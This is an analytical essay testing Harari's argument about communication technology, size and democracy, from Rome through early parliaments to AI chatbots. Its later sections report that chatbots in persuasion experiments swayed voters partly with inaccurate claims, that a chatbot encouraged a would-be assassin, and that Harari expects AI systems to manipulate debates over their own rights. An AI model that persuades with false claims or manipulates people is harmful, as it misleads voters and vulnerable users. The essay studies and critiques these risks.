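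So a speaker's words reached more people than the few hundred or few thousand who could hear him. But news moved slowly, and a regular supply of it cost money. A letter Caesar sent Cicero from Britain in 54 BCE took almost four weeks to arrive. A landowner in southern Italy with friends in Rome could follow politics at this pace. His tenants may have heard little except when someone came back from the city, and they had hardly any way to answer.

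### What brought the Republic down?

Political killing began in Rome more than forty years before most Italians became citizens. In 133 BCE the tribune Tiberius Gracchus passed a law to redistribute public land despite the Senate's objections, and broke with custom by standing for re-election. A group of senators killed him. In 121 BCE his brother Gaius, who had proposed further reforms, died in street fighting with a militia organised by a consul. In Carroll's interview *Edward Watts on the End of the Roman Republic*, the historian explains that the Republic had relied on unwritten limits. Its leaders and assemblies had legal powers that could do great damage if used to the full, and for a long time nobody used them that way. The people who broke these limits mostly lived in the same city and knew each other well, so a lack of communication is unlikely to explain why the limits failed.

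Harari's explanation fits the next stage better. In 91 BCE many of Rome's Italian allies rebelled, mainly because Rome had refused them citizenship. Rome gave in during the conflict, known as the Social War, and made them citizens. The census count more than doubled, from about 394,000 citizens in 115 BCE to the total recorded in 70/69 BCE, and many of the new citizens lived several days' journey from the voting place.

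The new citizens' votes quickly became a cause of civil war. Rome had at first confined these Italians to a few of its 35 tribes, where their votes would count for little. In 88 BCE the tribune Publius Sulpicius wanted to spread them across all 35. He allied himself with the general Marius, and an assembly voted to give Marius command of a profitable eastern war that had been assigned to the consul Sulla. Sulla responded by marching his army on Rome. The growth of the citizen body therefore contributed to the Republic's troubles. But the quarrel was about how much the Italians' votes should count and who would lead an army, and faster news would not have settled either question.

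The soldiers' behaviour also counts against the claim about Rome. The Greek historian Appian says Sulla's men feared that Marius would take other troops to the lucrative war in the east. When officers came to take over the army, the soldiers stoned them, and all but one of Sulla's senior officers refused to march on Rome. The soldiers knew what the assembly had decided, and they marched because of it. Roman soldiers increasingly depended on their generals for plunder and land when they left the army, which gave them a reason to put a commander before the state.

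Harari could reply that many of these soldiers came from the countryside, could rarely vote, and might have respected the assembly more if it had represented them. This is plausible but hard to test, and land or regular pensions from the state might have secured their loyalty just as well.

After 88 BCE, rivalry between a few powerful men grew more destructive. Sulla seized Rome again in 82 BCE, became dictator and had thousands of opponents killed. He restricted the powers of the people, but most of his reforms lasted less than a decade after his death in 78 BCE. Caesar brought his army into Italy in 49 BCE and started another series of civil wars, which ended with his heir Augustus as sole ruler. The Syrians in Harari's account became citizens long after the Republic fell, so they cannot help explain its failure.

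*Reason* objects that Harari has the relationship between communication and the Republic's fall partly backwards. Caesar spent nine years fighting in Gaul and needed voters in Rome to remember him, so he sent home reports of his victories, the *Commentaries*, which people probably read aloud to large audiences. On this account, good communications helped him become a dictator.

The objection is fair, but historians disagree about whether Caesar published his reports year by year or all together, and nobody can measure how many votes they won. Harari could also accept most of it. A general who sends the capital his own version of a war isn't conversing with the citizens, and Roman communications may have been good enough for propaganda but too slow for a debate across Italy. In that case, Harari's claim about size would still hold, but the Republic's fall would also have depended on who could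 use the available channels, not only on how far they reached.

### What Rome could have done with messengers and ballots

Some obstacles to voting had nothing to do with technology. Mouritsen notes that the Romans did not allow voting assemblies on market days, when country people might have been in the city anyway. He also finds no sign that they tried to enlarge the voting places as the number of citizens grew, or that anyone under the Republic proposed letting people vote near their homes.

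Rome could easily have let distant towns vote on its laws, though it could not have exchanged arguments with them quickly. A rider covering 50 kilometres a day could have taken a bill to the toe of Italy in two weeks. The Romans already waited about 24 days before voting on a law, so a town there would have had ten days to discuss the bill before it voted, and the results could have reached Rome two weeks later. Amending the bill in response to objections from the towns would have taken another month or more.

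Augustus tried something like this. Suetonius writes in his biography of the emperor (chapter 46) that Augustus founded 28 colonies in Italy and let their town councillors vote for candidates for office in Rome by sending sealed votes to the capital in time for election day. The scheme shows that Roman officials could collect votes from distant towns with the means they had. But it left out ordinary citizens, and it began when Augustus already had great influence over who won. Suetonius doesn't say how long it lasted or whether the votes ever changed a result.

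The election notices at Pompeii, which Harari cites, provide evidence about ordinary voters. The town elected two pairs of officials every year, and thousands of these painted notices were on its walls when Vesuvius buried it in 79 CE. Neighbours, trade groups such as the fruit sellers, and even women, who could not vote, put their names to recommendations. Other towns had detailed voting procedures. A bronze charter from Málaga in Spain, from the same period, required citizens to vote by ballot in separate enclosures, with men from other voting groups guarding each box. If towns could do this for their own officials, they could have done it on the same day for the consuls. The notices don't show whether people in Pompeii could have compared candidates from distant parts of Italy whom they had never seen, because in a local election many voters knew the candidates or knew someone who did.

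Rome's Italian allies came closer to a system of delegates like those of the Greek leagues. When they rebelled in 91 BCE, they set up a state with its capital at Corfinium, in the mountains east of Rome. The Greek historian Diodorus says it had a common senate of 500 men, two consuls and twelve praetors. He doesn't explain how the rebels chose the senators, so they may have been unelected local nobles. Rome ended the revolt partly by force and partly by offering the Italians Roman citizenship under its existing voting rules.

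## Did newspapers make large democracies possible, and what follows for AI?

As far as historians know, no ancient state with millions of citizens governed itself through elected delegates, so ancient history can't show whether such a state would have worked without newspapers. Later European history is a better test of the size claim, because large representative bodies met in Europe for centuries before the first newspapers appeared in the early 1600s. Harari discusses the later cases of Poland-Lithuania, the Dutch Republic and the United States.

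### Parliaments before newspapers

Parliaments began in Spain in the twelfth century and spread across Catholic Europe between 1200 and 1500, according to van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker, in *The rise and decline of European parliaments, 1188–1789*. Most people had no say in who sat in them. But even when travel was no faster than a horse, delegates came in from the regions, bargained with a king over taxes and carried the result home. Rome never set up this kind of representation for its distant citizens.

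Stasavage (2010), in *When Distance Mattered*, argues that an active parliament was much easier to sustain in a compact state because travel and communication were expensive. He borrows his reasoning from corporate finance. Towns would help a king raise money only if they could check how he spent it, and checking required regular meetings. If the representatives lived far away, the meetings could cost more than they were worth.

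In *State Formation, Regime Change, and Economic Development*, Møller (2017) describes how Stasavage tested this on 24 European states. Stasavage recorded whether each state had an assembly, how often it met, and whether it could veto taxes or audit spending, then compared these records with the average straight-line distance a representative had to travel. In the smallest quarter of states, assemblies met more than once every two years on average. In the largest quarter, they met less than once every three years. Large states were also less likely to have an assembly at all, or one that could audit spending. The pattern held when he allowed for population and the threat of war, and when he left out the city-states.

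This is good evidence for Harari's mechanism, but it supports a weaker claim than his. Distance made representation rarer and less thorough, but not impossible. Distance was unrelated to the power to veto taxes, which an assembly could use without meeting often. Straight-line distance also reflects both slow news and expensive travel, and a newspaper helps only with the first.

Print doesn't explain what happened next very well either. Van Zanden and colleagues show that between 1500 and 1800, parliaments lost influence in southern and central Europe and gained it in the Netherlands and Britain. All of these places had printing presses. Harari can answer that he never called large democracy inevitable, and that the Dutch and the British were unusually keen newspaper readers. But the Dutch rebel provinces renounced their Spanish king in 1581 and governed themselves through an assembly of provincial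 delegates, decades before the earliest surviving Dutch newspaper, which dates from 1618. Newspapers may have led more people to follow Dutch politics, but they can't have created the representative system.

### Fifty thousand noblemen in a field?

Poland-Lithuania was one of the largest states in Europe, and from 1573 every nobleman in it could vote for the king in person. Felicia Roşu describes the procedure in a chapter of Chwalba and Zamorski (2021), *The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth*. Voters met outside Warsaw and argued for weeks. Each province first worked out a preference, and speakers then tried to win over the provinces that disagreed. A choice counted as legitimate only once nobody openly objected. The new king also had to accept written conditions, including one that allowed citizens to withdraw their obedience if he abused his power. By Harari's definition, this is a strong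 self-correcting mechanism that operated over a huge territory.

It involved few people, however. Witnesses in 1573 reported 40,000 to 50,000 voters. Kopczyński doubts this in *Mobs or Citizens*, partly because so many people would have been hard to feed. A Swedish army of 5,800 men needed 5.8 tonnes of bread and 17,000 litres of beer a day, and the voters camped for two and a half months. Lists of voters survive from 1632 onwards and usually contain fewer than 10,000 names. Those of 1632, 1648 and 1674 have between 3,450 and 4,352, by Roşu's figures. Kopczyński estimates that the Polish part of the state had about 95,000 adult noblemen in the late sixteenth century, so a typical election drew perhaps 4 or 5 percent of those entitled to vote. The figure is rough because some voters left without signing and the estimate leaves out Lithuania, but it is close to the turnout historians suggest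 for Rome.

Two barriers kept these numbers low. The law excluded everyone who wasn't a nobleman, about 97 percent of a population of three million, and newspapers could not have changed that. The cost of attending kept most noblemen away. Kopczyński identified 1,294 of the voters from the province of Masovia in 1669. Wealthy nobles with their own peasants made up 34 percent of them, but only 14 percent of the province's noble taxpayers. Turnout was highest in the districts next to the electoral field. Faster news would have told a poor nobleman more about the candidates, but he would still have had to pay for the trip.

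### Why Americans could vote in larger numbers

In the United States, more than 350,000 men voted for president in 1824, over thirty times as many as the 11,271 on the Polish list of 1669. The country's first telegraph line opened in 1844, and radio came later still, so if mass communication made the 1824 election possible, the medium must have been newspapers. The country had hundreds of them by 1824, and the post office carried them cheaply.

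But Americans also voted close to home, while the Poles had to ride to Warsaw. That difference would have produced a large gap in turnout even if both countries had had the same newspapers. The sealed votes from Augustus's colonies suggest that local voting needed no technology that Rome lacked.

James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, wrote in *Public Opinion*, a December 1791 essay in the National Gazette, that the larger a country is, the harder it is to find out what its people really think and the easier it is to counterfeit their opinion. He added that people in a large country feel individually insignificant, which may be bad for liberty. His remedy was anything that helps opinions circulate, which he called "equivalent to a contraction of territorial limits".

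Madison often supports Harari here, since he thought newspapers in effect made a country smaller. But he also listed good roads, domestic trade, and representatives who travel to the capital and come back. Rome had the roads and the trade, but it lacked representatives as well as newspapers.

The founders of modern democracies chose representation partly on principle, not only because their countries were large. Markoff (2024), in *Geographic Tunnel Vision and the Past and Future of Democracy*, reviews scholarship showing that Madison and others rejected Athenian direct participation as mob rule and a way to plunder the rich. They wanted ordinary citizens to choose their rulers periodically and otherwise leave governing to those rulers. Such a system needs much less national conversation than Athens did, which is one reason it could spread over a continent.

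### Do larger states tend towards autocracy?

If size made democracy unworkable before modern media, large premodern states should have been consistently more autocratic than small ones. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) tested this by scoring 40 cases from 31 societies on an index of autocracy from 0 to 6. Experts on each society answered simple questions, such as whether it had a central palace, whether its monuments glorified individual rulers, and whether it had open squares where many people could gather. Archaeologists can answer many of these questions without written records.

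Population explained only about 11 percent of the variation in the index (R² = 0.112). In *What Archaeology Reveals About the Rise of All Powerful Rulers*, a popular article in Nautilus, Feinman puts it at around a quarter, which still leaves most of the variation to other causes. How a government paid for itself explained far more of it. Reliance on sources that a ruler could monopolise, such as mines, trade routes, royal estates and war booty, explained about 54 percent. A suggested explanation is that a ruler who lives on taxes has to bargain with the people who pay them, unlike a ruler with a silver mine. Athens was a democracy despite having silver mines, slaves and tribute from its empire, but one exception doesn't rule out the correlation.

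I don't think this refutes the size claim, because a weak correlation across all sizes doesn't rule out an upper limit.

The index also counts open squares and public writing as signs of inclusion, so it partly measures communication. The sample isn't random either. The team chose societies its members knew well, and seven of the 40 cases are Rome at different dates. Still, the results make it hard to treat size as the main reason that premodern states were autocratic.

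These cases suggest that representation and communication both mattered, but at different stages. Representation let people across a large territory take part in government, and it worked, in a limited way, with letters and horses. Newspapers then made it easier for a much larger electorate to follow what its representatives were doing. The evidence for the second step is weaker because newspapers spread alongside literacy, wealth and wider voting rights, and their effects are hard to separate.

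### From attention to intimacy

Harari's warning about AI starts from social media, where, he argues in the *Times* essay, companies designed algorithms to keep users engaged, and trial and error showed that greed, hate and fear worked best. Those algorithms mostly promoted what people had written. Chatbots can write the content themselves and hold a conversation, so Harari thinks the contest is moving from attention to intimacy. A close friend can change someone's mind in a way that a broadcast can't, and a company or government could now produce millions of chatbots that act like close friends.

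He says that a citizen who argues about politics with a bot posing as a human wastes time, because a propaganda bot isn't open to persuasion. Everything the citizen says also helps the bot adjust its arguments.

His most alarming example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with a chatbot "girlfriend", which encouraged him. Harari acknowledges that Chail thought of the plan himself and apparently already had mental difficulties. The case shows that a chatbot can reinforce a dangerous idea in a vulnerable person, but not that chatbots can sway an electorate.

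Harari has repeated and extended the argument in 2026. In August he told an Economist podcast that AI companions learn their users' "emotional buttons" over hours of daily contact, according to 凤凰网's *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expects AI systems to argue for their own rights and to manipulate that debate. He wants people to decide how much influence to give these systems before they become harder to resist. In October, in the London conversation published by The Nerve, he rejected comparisons with the printing press because AIs are "agents, not tools". He had told Jiménez Barca in July that an AI weapon could choose its own target, while a knife can't decide whether to cut salad or kill someone.

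His main proposal is to ban "counterfeit humans", meaning bots that pretend to be people. AIs could still join conversations as long as they identified themselves. He argues that freedom of speech belongs to humans and does not protect bots.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

Two large sets of experiments from December 2025 bear on this. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in Science, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues used 19 language models to try to change the views of nearly 77,000 people in Britain through conversations about 707 political issues. They then compared these people's views with those of a control group, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims that the models made.

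The models persuaded people, but mostly not in the way Harari describes. Tailoring arguments to the individual had only a small effect. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51 percent more persuasive, and a better prompt up to 27 percent. These methods worked largely by getting the model to include more facts and evidence, but they also made its claims less accurate.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature), Hause Lin and colleagues studied real elections by randomly assigning voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. These effects were larger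 than those researchers usually find for television advertisements. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. Here too, the models relied mainly on facts and evidence, some of them false, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

These results make Harari's general worry more credible but his specific mechanism less so, since a chatbot doesn't need to be anyone's intimate friend to change a vote. However, the participants had short conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, and Harari is worried about companions that people talk to for months. An experiment of this kind can't rule out that personal knowledge matters much more in a long relationship. The researchers also recruited their participants, whereas a campaign would have to persuade voters to spend ten minutes with its bot, and its opponents would have bots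 too.

The results are also a problem for the proposed ban. Lin's participants knew they were talking to an AI, and many of them changed their views anyway. A labelling rule would stop bots from faking a crowd of supporters, which is close to what Madison meant by counterfeiting public opinion, but it wouldn't stop a labelled bot from making misleading arguments. If enforcing the rule meant that websites had to check that every user was human, people might also lose the ability to write anonymously, as Madison did when he defended the Constitution in newspapers as "Publius".

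### Does a new medium have to cause upheaval?

None of this establishes the technology-change claim, that a major new medium is likely to bring upheaval. Harari's own history counts against a simple version of it, because he says radio helped both modern democracy and modern totalitarianism. If so, something other than radio must have determined which one a country got, such as who controlled the transmitters and whether courts and elections could restrain those people.

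The United States adopted the telegraph, radio and television and remained a democracy throughout. It also fought a civil war 17 years after its first telegraph line opened, but few historians would name the telegraph ahead of slavery as the cause. One difficulty in testing the claim is that upheavals and new media are both common, so anyone who allows a gap of two decades will nearly always find an upheaval following a new medium.

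Harari could reply that AI differs from newspapers. Newspapers took generations to reach most citizens, which gave countries time to develop libel laws, professional editors and habits of scepticism, while chatbots spread within a few years. Chatbots can also answer their users, remember what they said and decide for themselves what to tell them next, which no newspaper could do. This is his strongest reason for concern, and the persuasion experiments give it some support.

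Harari's argument that AI is unlike any earlier medium is separate from his historical argument. If he is right, the effects of newspapers on democracy, or of their absence on Rome, are weak evidence of what AI will do. He assumes that AI resembles earlier technologies when he infers upheaval from the past, but he also argues that AI is more dangerous because it differs from them.

Some of the evidence about AI is encouraging. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that mediates between people who disagree. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse, the members ranked and criticised them, and the system revised the top-ranked one. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators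 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The members never talked to each other directly, so it's debatable whether this was a conversation in Harari's sense. The process does resemble one job of the Athenian Council, turning scattered opinions into a proposal that people could vote on.
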